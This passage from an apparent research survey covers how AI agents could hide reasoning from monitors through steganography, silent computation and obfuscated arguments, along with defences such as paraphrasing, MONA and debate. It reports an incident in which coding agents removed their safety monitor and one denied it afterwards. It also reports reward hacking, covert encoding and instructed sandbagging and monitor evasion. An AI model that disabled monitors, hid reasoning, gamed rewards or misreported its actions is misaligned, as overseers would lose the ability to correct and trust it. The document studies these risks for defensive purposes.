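The usual defence is to have another model reword the notes, keeping their meaning, before the agent reads them again. Suppose that at each of the 40 places the rewriter leaves the agent's wording alone with probability 0.1. Otherwise it draws one of the four wordings at random, which may happen to be the original. The agent's choice then survives with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and each of the other three wordings appears with probability 0.225. If the agent can't tell which choices the rewriter replaced, the information left in each is:

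2 + 0.325 log₂ 0.325 + 3 × 0.225 log₂ 0.225 ≈ 0.02 bits

Across 40 choices, that comes to about 0.8 bits, too little to name one of three suppliers reliably. An agent that could tell which choices were untouched would have four of them on average, worth 8 bits. Replacing the words therefore cuts the capacity to a tenth, and the agent's uncertainty about which words were replaced cuts it to a tenth again.

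Rewording lowers the rate at which text carries hidden information, but it doesn't cap the total. A comparison twice as long would leave about 1.6 bits, roughly enough for a supplier's name. (An agent would do worse than this in practice, since codes only approach the theoretical limit on long messages.)

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much information hidden in real text survives rewording. Training models to hide information well would have been expensive, so they wrote programs that hid random bits in language models' answers. GPT-3.5 then reworded the answers, and the programs tried to recover the bits. The programs could use tools and tricks that a model of the time was unlikely to learn, so the results should overstate what such a model could have hidden.

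One study estimated capacity from how often a hidden message came back intact. Under its formula, a 30-bit message that survives 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits of capacity. Several programs hid multiple bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After the answers were reworded, almost none of the programs got more than 2 bits through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

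At 3 bits per kilobyte, a short answer has very little room for a hidden calculation. But if the same rate held over 100 kilobytes of an agent's notes, 300 bits would survive rewording. Even a short reworded text might be able to carry a decision as small as the choice of a supplier.

### What rewording leaves, and what it costs

These figures cover wording that can change while the meaning stays the same. Meaning can carry hidden information too, and a faithful paraphrase will preserve it. Suppose the agent illustrates a point about delivery with one of 100 past orders, any of which would have served. Its choice can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The sequence of ideas can carry information in the same way. If the rules let the agent arrange its five comparisons freely, its choice among the 120 possible arrangements can carry about 6.9 bits.

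Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge both problems. A rewriter may recognise that the choice of an example looks arbitrary but be unable to find a better one. In code, it may not know whether two operations can be swapped without breaking the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual examples and enforcing coding standards that leave fewer optional choices. For the purchasing agent, a fixed order of comparison and a rule about which past orders to cite would have much the same effect.

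How much rewording lowers quality depends on the task. When GPT-3.5 reworded GPT-4's solutions to mathematics questions, the solutions kept most of their quality, as judged by GPT-4. On a more varied set of instructions, quality fell by 8%. At 2023 prices, rewording added about 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time. The rewriter also has to be weak enough that nobody suspects it of decoding the hidden reasoning and passing it on. But the further the agent's ability exceeds the rewriter's, the more likely the rewriter is to damage good reasoning it can't follow.

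If a developer rewords the notes during training, the model may learn a code that survives rewording. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), Schulz suggests rewording the notes only at deployment. If the model performs as well with reworded notes as with its own, that is some evidence that it wasn't relying on their exact wording. The paraphrasability score of Liu and colleagues uses the same idea.

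Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues describe a more elaborate test that Anthropic has used. The company collects reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains two copies of the original base model, one on each version. If the copy trained on the original wording does better, that wording may have carried information that the paraphrase lost.

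Both results are hard to interpret. If the rewriter dropped a legitimate step, harmless reasoning could look encoded. The test could also miss a code the first model was using, because the code may survive the rewording or the new copies may fail to learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Codes that models have learned

Roger and Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to encode its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The task was to agree with a user's politics, which the model had to infer from an indirect clue in a short biography. Models trained to answer immediately matched the user's views 54% of the time. Models that learned to record the intermediate result in their choice among bland sentences matched them 80% of the time. Choosing the sentences at random gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the information encoded in the choice. But the researchers had supplied the code,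 along with 2,000 worked examples, and in two of the six training runs the model still failed to learn to use it accurately.

Skaf and colleagues trained small models without giving them a code to use. They rewarded right answers and penalized certain strings in the chain of thought, which a program found by searching the text. On multiplication problems, they banned the usual ways of writing the operation. The model switched to an expression that wasn't on the banned list, and did so again each time the list grew, even when it reached about 70 entries.

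In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips, without naming either side. It invented stand-ins for the two sides and answered correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers started its notes with a fixed stand-in, regardless of which side was up, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, because the model continued from the false entry. Starting the notes in the same format but without a stand-in did not lower accuracy. The model was therefore using the stand-ins to reach its answers.

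A third task involved stories about named characters. The model learned to avoid the names it was penalized for, and also replaced names that had never appeared in its training. Skaf and colleagues worry that penalizing something trivial, such as swearing, could likewise teach a model to disguise what it writes more generally. The coin task was the only one in which they tested whether the substitutes affected the answer, so the evidence that the substitutes for names carried information is weaker.

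All of these codes were hidden only from a string search. A person reading the coin notes could soon have worked out what the stand-ins meant, so Schulz and colleagues do not count this as steganographic reasoning. The codes were also hard for the model to discover. Only one of the three final runs on the coin task succeeded, despite extensive tuning to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when the researchers suggested a code or added successful examples to its training.

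### Models that are told to hide their reasoning

Researchers can also tell a capable model to use a code and check whether it can. Schulz and colleagues report that Zolkowski and co-authors tried this with frontier models in 2025. The models could hide messages, but the most hidden reasoning they managed was tracking one binary value through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate the small accuracy gain that this seemed to bring, and concluded that it probably didn't come from hidden reasoning.

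*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 34 models could hide a given sequence of digits in an answer to an unrelated question. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight separate digits perfectly, but no model could reproduce a whole sequence of 16 digits or more.

Karpov then gave five models hidden problems that each model solved with visible reasoning but failed when it answered directly. A model succeeded if it used hidden text to correctly solve a problem it could not solve without that text, and a monitor did not detect it. No model succeeded on more than 11% of the problems of any type, and most scores were zero.

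In a comparison condition, the models wrote 400 full stops before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems this way that it did not solve covertly, and it solved no problems covertly that it failed with the full stops. Writing the full stops may have given it time to compute silently. Some of the successes may have come from getting a second attempt at a problem it had failed once, but the covert condition was also a second attempt, and the model solved far fewer problems in it.

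These scores partly measure willingness, because some models refused or ignored the instruction. Karpov also excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from the problem-solving test because it returned empty responses. Refusal is welcome in a product, but it provides little evidence of what the model could do.

Schulz and colleagues both instructed and trained models to hide their working in an ordinary answer. They switched off the chain of thought so that a failure could not come from poor control over it. With reinforcement learning, a model with 35 billion parameters learned an undisguised code almost immediately and learned to hide given values within about 100 training steps. It never learned to hide a calculation reliably. After 760 steps, its hidden entries were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

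The model's first entries were correct and the later ones were close to guesses, so it had probably worked out a few steps silently and recorded them, without using the record to go further. Training on fully worked examples did eventually produce hidden reasoning in some models, but it took them 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a message. In several other cases, hidden reasoning never appeared.

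### Measuring hidden information by what a reader gains

A monitor that looks for suspicious wording will miss a good code and flag harmless oddities. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose judging a text by how much it helps different readers. One reader is the model suspected of using a code. The other is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each attempts the same question with and without the text, and the "steganographic gap" is the difference between their gains:

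gap = (suspect's score with the text − without it) − (trusted reader's score with the text − without it)

Suppose an auditor removes the purchasing agent's final recommendation and asks a fresh copy of the agent and the trusted reader to say what it was. Without the notes, each is right 40% of the time. With them, the copy is right 90% of the time and the trusted reader 50%. The notes therefore raise the copy's accuracy by 50 points and the trusted reader's by 10. Dividing the 40-point difference by the copy's 50-point gain gives 0.8, meaning that the trusted reader could not extract four fifths of the useful information.

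On the coin task, the divided gap was 0.92 when a model trained to use stand-ins wrote the notes and the trusted reader had never seen the stand-ins. It was about zero when both readers were copies of the same model. Letting the trusted reader reason for longer narrowed the gap, because the reader began to work out what the stand-ins meant. A rewriter trained to close the gap nearly eliminated it by making the notes clearer to the trusted reader, and the model that wrote the notes could still use the rewritten version.

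The measure also shows that anyone can read some apparent codes. When Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues repeated the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the model learned to convey its decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained model could use the tone just as well, so there was no gap. The model in the original experiment went through a similar stage and developed a private code only after much more training.

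The auditor has to give the readers the right task, though. In one test, the researchers showed the trusted reader notes in which the words were in cipher but the numbers were not. The gap was near zero when the readers had to solve the mathematics problem, and large when they had to spot remarks about being tested. A gap can also appear without any code if the trusted reader is less capable, so the researchers recommend comparing several trusted readers. An agent that recognises the audit could also pretend to get less from its notes than it does.

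### How likely is it?

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They offer three possible reasons: training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have limited control over what they write there, and the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments support the third reason. They suggest the skill is hard to learn because the model must read the previous hidden result, calculate the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer about something else in one pass through the network.

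Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a code that the model has already happened to use, and silent computation is often an easier way to get the same reward. It needs no encoding convention, and rewriting the text can't disrupt it. An agent swayed by one email, for example, doesn't need a code to act on it. Silent computation is also becoming more useful. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any chain of thought.

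Encoded reasoning is a concern on problems too long for a model to solve silently. The model has to write something down, and if a monitor penalizes plain reasoning, using a code is one of the few ways left to keep the reward. The ability to hide messages also seems to be growing. Karpov found that average accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.55 across three versions of Claude Opus, although newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

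The strongest evidence on this side comes from an exception in Schulz and colleagues' results. They gave models a visible task of trying out many ways to pack a bag, where it hardly mattered which ones the model tried. With so many arbitrary choices, hidden reasoning appeared under every method. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. The other eight models tested with only instructions and examples failed.

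A model with 397 billion parameters, much larger than the one in the main experiments, learned to use the hidden record when the reward depended only on the final hidden answer. The smaller model failed under the same reward, and the larger one didn't have to invent a code because the researchers had described one in the prompt. But real agents also make many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program, and a rewriter would have trouble telling which of them matter. The researchers could not afford to train frontier models this way and would like the companies that build them to try it.

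## Is a plan safe when every step was approved?

Suppose an evaluator approves any action with less than a 2% chance of causing harm, and an agent proposes fifty actions with a 1% chance each. Every action passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

The evaluator has approved a plan with a 39.5% chance of harm without misjudging any action. To keep the plan's risk below 2%, the evaluator could approve only actions with a risk of about 0.04% or less. The plan's risk also depends on how the individual risks are related. It stays at 1% if all fifty actions would fail in the same circumstances and rises to 50% if no two can fail together. An evaluator who scores actions one at a time is unlikely to learn which case is closer to the truth.

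Adding up risks only helps when each action carries some risk of its own, but actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document and then sends an email. Both actions are routine, but together they can leak any passwords in the document. The paper uses "safety drift" for a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context, yet the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. A monitor that judges each action independently must therefore miss such runs.

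The purchasing agent could do something similar. When it gave supplier C an extra point at every step, an evaluator could have added up the small errors. Now suppose its ratings are all fair, but it can also propose minimum requirements, and company policy is to keep at least two suppliers in competition. The agent first proposes delivery within five days, which rules out only A. Later it proposes a two-year warranty, which rules out only B. Both requirements are sensible, and either one alone would leave two suppliers, but together they leave only C. An evaluator who checks each requirement against the original list will approve both, while one who checks the warranty requirement against the current shortlist will see that it breaks the policy.

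A running record works here because the company knows which property of the plan to track. It is much less useful against a harm nobody has thought of, so Ought's proposal to split long tasks into short ones still needs somebody to check how the short tasks fit together.

### Training without credit for later reward

Training can push an agent towards harmful combinations. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for reward that arrives later, so it can reinforce an action whose only merit is that it makes a high score easier to get. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes that credit away. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises:

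Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards

MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to work towards a distant goal, but only through steps whose usefulness the evaluator can foresee.

For example, suppose the purchasing agent first writes a questionnaire for suppliers and then recommends one. The reward for the recommendation depends on how well that supplier scores on the agent's own questionnaire. A thorough questionnaire is hard to score well on, and an easy one guarantees full marks. The evaluator finds the easy one a little thin but doesn't realise what it is for:

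| Questionnaire | Evaluator's estimate | Later reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

With the same scores, ordinary training favours the easy questionnaire and MONA favours the thorough one. MONA trains the recommendation on its reward of 0.5 or 1.0, but doesn't count that reward towards the questionnaire. To do this, the developer splits each recorded episode into single steps before updating the network. The evaluator doesn't have to detect the trick, but it must rate the better questionnaire higher. If the evaluator had rated the easy one at 0.9, MONA would have reinforced it too.

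Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent had learned to exploit this gap. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the recorded reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate tests that the agent hadn't written. The setup made cheating attractive, because the researchers penalized long programs and told the model to act like a bad programmer so that it would have something left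 to learn.

The loan experiment allows a more exact check. In the invented data, an applicant's finances gave the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always gave it. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

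In one run of the same experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality without mentioning it, which complicates the usual explanation of why it hid the information. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so a penalty may not be necessary for an agent to learn a hidden signal.

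The third setting was a four-by-four grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original researchers' released data. Ordinary training ended with this cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. However, the evaluator's estimates came from an agent that already solved the task as intended, and nobody would have such an agent for a task worth automating.

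Heath replaced those estimates with ones from a model that had to learn what counts as good behaviour. His best run produced no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole probably hasn't learned to block a camera first, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

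### What MONA leaves in place

The evaluator has to base approval on a forecast rather than on an observed outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried grading each loan summary by giving it to a fixed copy of a model and checking the resulting decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, the fixed model responded to the tone, and the cheating returned. Cheating could also return if the evaluator consulted forecasters who noticed the hidden signal, because they might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent would earn it improperly.

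MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

Even with a good evaluator and small steps, actions that were each approved can do harm together. Fifty independent 1% risks give a 39.5% chance that at least one harm occurs, however the developer trained the agent. An agent can also stumble on a harmful combination whose first step looks good. MONA stops training from searching for such combinations, which helps because reinforcement learning is far more likely to find them than chance is.

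MONA does not remove an aim that the agent already has. In the grid, it did retrain an agent that began by always blocking the camera, but that agent blocked the camera during training, where low approval could correct it. If the purchasing agent wanted C to win for its own reasons and proposed only steps that the evaluator liked, training would have nothing to correct.

### How much could such an agent do?

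Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepts that training of this kind would avoid gradually teaching an agent to seek power in the world, but he doubts the agent would be very useful. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. The question might be excellent, but the evaluator would need to know a lot about metallurgy and the design so far to see why.

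The evaluator has to do more than approve good proposals when they appear. The agent has no stake in the aeroplane and learns only to propose what the evaluator will rate highly, so the evaluator has to rate a useful question above a thousand similar ones that would achieve nothing. In the extreme case, the evaluator would have to redo much of the project. Byrnes expects the problem to be worst for actions that are valuable because of what the agent might learn from them.

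Farquhar and colleagues have a partial answer. They prove that if the evaluator's estimates equal the true long-run value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA produces an agent that does as well as possible. If the estimates equal the value an expert would get by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume the evaluator can accurately value every action, which Byrnes thinks evaluators will be unable to do. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that MONA would probably not have found "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game went. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most cheating.

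Byrnes also objects that training the agent to be competent would probably give it preferences about later events, even though no later event earns reward. Suppose the agent deliberates privately for hours before each proposal. To do that well, it would have to learn to plan and to understand its own situation. It would also benefit from forecasting what happens after each action, because the evaluator's opinion depends partly on the same forecast. The resulting preferences would usually lead to proposals the evaluator likes. But they might not when the agent saw an opportunity that the evaluator didn't, and a step the evaluator had approved could then be the start of the agent's own plan.

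Byrnes would worry less about this if the agent instead got nearly all its competence from imitating human writing. But he would then attribute the agent's safety to the imitation, and approval would add little. Limiting the agent's private deliberation would also reassure him, but he thinks such an agent could not figure out anything difficult.

His argument assumes that advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement and will plan using an internal model of the world, and he says readers who expect something else may reasonably disagree. Current agents combine a lot of imitation learning with a growing amount of reinforcement learning, so his objection partly applies to them. It is strongest when the agent thinks for a long time between approvals, because the approvals then cover the smallest share of what it does.

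### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Approving a plan step by step assumes that somebody could point to a bad step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that even a capable, honest critic who is sure that the conclusion is wrong can be unable to do this. They were studying debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and the process repeats until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

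In debate experiments on physics questions, with people playing all the roles, researchers found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could say where the mistake was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A standard test shows that it has prime factors, but finding them is too hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors. An honest opponent can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor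 proves little. They found no comparable clue in the physics arguments.

Suppose an agent's business case has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw in an unknown place. An evaluator who examines fifty steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, every step they examine is correct, as it would be in a sound argument. Distrusting all long arguments would not help, because honest ones are long too. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had about thirty claims each even with less than half of the detail filled in, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to decide in their favour. If the claims are independent, 99% confidence in each of thirty gives only 74% confidence in all of them.

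Barnes and Christiano conclude that an evaluator can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. Their experiments used a few questions and human debaters, so they don't measure how often a trained agent would produce flawed arguments that an evaluator can't catch. The experiments do suggest that an agent could produce one without knowing where it fails, in which case even a fully honest account of its reasoning would not reveal the flaw.

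### Giving the critic a different job

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent form of debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one subclaim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches something a person can judge.

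If the estimator suspects a mistake somewhere in the 1,000-step business case, it can give many steps a slightly lower probability. The prover must then identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it has no reliable way to do this and loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. This improves on the older protocol, where the honest side might have had to solve a problem like factoring.

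The proofs assume that the problem breaks down repeatedly into smaller problems, and that a short enough proof, which can appeal to human judgment, exists whether the right answer is yes or no. They also assume that the honest prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument needs all fifty of its claims to be true. If the claims are independent and the estimator lowers the probability of each from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 60%. If the argument needed any forty of the fifty to be true, the probability would barely change.

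An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are right. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so this limits the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, but the loss of usefulness could be large. If Barnes and Christiano are right that many important decisions have no robust justification, an agent limited to stable arguments might be unable to prove in those cases that its best plan is good. The theorems also apply to debaters who play well, and we don't yet know whether training produces them.

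### Reading the whole trajectory

A simpler remedy is to show a monitor the agent's trajectory, meaning all its actions and their results so far, instead of only the latest action. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) explains why single actions are hard to judge. An agent that copies an image, for example, may be making a backup or stealing it. The study found that monitors were less successful with agents that operate a computer than with ordinary harmful prompts. Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning usually helped moderately, though in rare cases the monitor over-analysed a harmful action and judged it benign.

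A monitor that sees every step can still miss how the steps fit together. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that inspected the whole conversation after every turn caught 12.11% of users' successful attacks on chat models and flagged 15.1% of clean conversations.

Some researchers therefore ask monitors explicitly about the combination of steps. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instructs the monitor to look for trouble in a planned sequence even if each step looks reasonable, and to give the plan a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Others look for better evidence than the text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes TACIT, a detector that uses a language model's internal states. In one case study, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent acted without authorization. Two monitors that read only the text judged the trajectory safe. The researchers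 chose their case studies from trajectories that both monitors had missed, so the cases illustrate this kind of failure but don't show how common it is. In a broader test on harmful text, TACIT flagged more cases than a monitor designed to work while a model is writing, however early in the text the researchers compared them.

A verdict on the finished trajectory may come too late to prevent harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts an alarm as correct only if it falls within a set window. Alarms before the window earn no credit, even if the sequence turns out to be harmful, because crediting them would reward monitors that flag everything. The window can be hard to place. An agent given a harmful task in pieces may steal a password several steps before the piece that completes the harm, and it may work out what the task is for before it has received all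 the pieces.

The evaluator can get both context and an early warning by rereading the whole trajectory after every step, but this requires much more reading. If a plan has fifty steps of equal length, a monitor that reads each step once reads fifty steps' worth of text, while one that starts from the beginning each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps' worth. False alarms also add up. If each of the fifty checks had an independent 1% chance of flagging harmless work, the monitor would interrupt 39.5% of harmless plans. The real figure should be lower because successive checks cover mostly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, but a developer who tests a monitor on single checks will still underestimate how often it interrupts people.

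### A requirement that weakened in delegation

A trajectory can also pass through several agents, each seeing only part of it. OpenAI reported such a case in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that was copying code from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor that checks for misbehaviour. When it delegated the work to a subagent, it asked for monitoring only "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents treated this as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly, the first agent denied removing it.

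An evaluator who saw only the message to the subagent might well have approved it, since the change is obvious only when compared with the original instruction. But removing the monitor was itself a bad step, so this is only partly a case of acceptable steps adding up to harm. OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for such work and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. The company has since given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

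A related gap came more purely from how steps combine. OpenAI had seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software that ran unmonitored. Every check on the agent could have passed while nobody was watching the software it had started.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that the work was internal and that the agents did not hack any third party. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether its agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The loosened wording fits either explanation. People also leave out conditions when they summarise a task for somebody else. The agent's later denial is harder to explain as careless summarising, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do when it delegated the work.

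## What current frontier models can do and have been seen to do

One incident in which an agent removed its monitor can't show how often agents try to escape oversight or, separately, whether they could have hidden the attempt. Suppose a tester tells the purchasing agent to keep the office manager's email out of its notes, and it does. This shows that the agent can leave something out, but not how often it would do so unasked. Most of the striking results on recent models come from tests with an instruction like this, so they are better evidence of ability than of propensity, meaning how often a model does something unprompted.

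### Control over the written reasoning

Chain-of-thought controllability is how reliably a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a set of more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason entirely in lowercase, avoid certain words that are relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is a simple fraction:

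controllability = chains of thought that follow the instruction ÷ all chains of thought

Researchers would rather test whether a model with a harmful goal can keep it out of its reasoning, but they can't easily reproduce every motive a model might have. They instead give models harmless instructions, such as keeping an ordinary word out of their reasoning, and assume that a model that can't do this would also struggle to keep a plan out.

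The March results were reassuring. The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they had understood it. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

By September, OpenAI's new flagship model was following the instruction much more often than earlier models had. Its safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking just 1.7%.

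The length range matters because control is harder to maintain over a long text. If a model slips in one sentence out of 200, it will get through 50 sentences without a slip 78% of the time, but through 1,000 sentences less than 1% of the time. Comparing chains of similar length stops a model from scoring well just by writing less. The 60.9% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, which was not limited to that range. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary that quotes the system card at length, argues that the September figures understate the change because Astra fits more work into the same number of tokens. The commentary adds that Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, and that Astra has now caught up.

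The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend across developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on AISI's tests of unreleased models and concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, the researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

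### Hard problems without written work

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has less need to control what it writes. AISI measures this ability by giving models mathematics problems and having them answer without writing any steps. It rates each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports, while earlier models had solved problems that would take at most about 6 minutes.

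AISI had already tested Astra for the September system card, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reads the result as about 30 minutes. AISI warned then that it had little time for the analysis and that some of the test problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. The same overlap could affect the later figure. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

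A mathematics score is only a rough guide to what a model could do silently in a long sabotage project, where it would have to react to events it couldn't foresee.

### Why both abilities are growing

Lower perplexity, which OpenAI's November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues linked to better silent reasoning, has an exact definition. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

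perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity; a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning. This is a correlation, and these models also tend to differ in size and training data. But if the relationship is causal, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the purpose of the first stage of training is to make models better at predicting text.

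Some changes in architecture also help a model do more reasoning without writing it down. The one that has caused the most alarm is recurrent depth, in which a network passes text through some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. In the earlier example of a 100-layer network with 1,000 dependent steps, going through all the layers twice would cut the minimum number of written tokens from nine to four. Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, and OpenAI believes this has done minimal damage to monitorability so far.

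Tomek Korbak, who worked on both of OpenAI's controllability studies, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. The commentary questions whether this is the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than the earlier trend would predict. It also notes that in March, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the March result came from a model with seven billion parameters. But the two findings suggest that nobody can yet predict how a given training run will affect controllability. OpenAI had said in March that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

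Pachocki and colleagues call silent reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. One reason, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, is that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Low control doesn't guarantee monitorability either, because training that grades the reasoning could still make it less informative. A controllability score is therefore best used as OpenAI proposed in March, as an early warning that a developer should test monitoring directly.

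### When researchers tell a model to evade its monitor

OpenAI ran such direct tests on Astra with three kinds of monitor. One read the model's reasoning, another its actions and outputs, and the third everything, as OpenAI's monitors do in normal use. Researchers gave Astra a coding task and a harmful second task, and told it to complete the second without being detected by the monitor. Astra was much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. But without step-by-step guidance on the harmful task, it rarely got past any monitor except one set to react only to the most serious incidents. With guidance it did better, but monitors that examined its actions closely were still hard to evade.

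OpenAI was less confident about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When researchers told Astra to sandbag covertly, it did so in ways that even monitors built to detect sandbagging missed. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably. An action monitor is little help, because a deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake.

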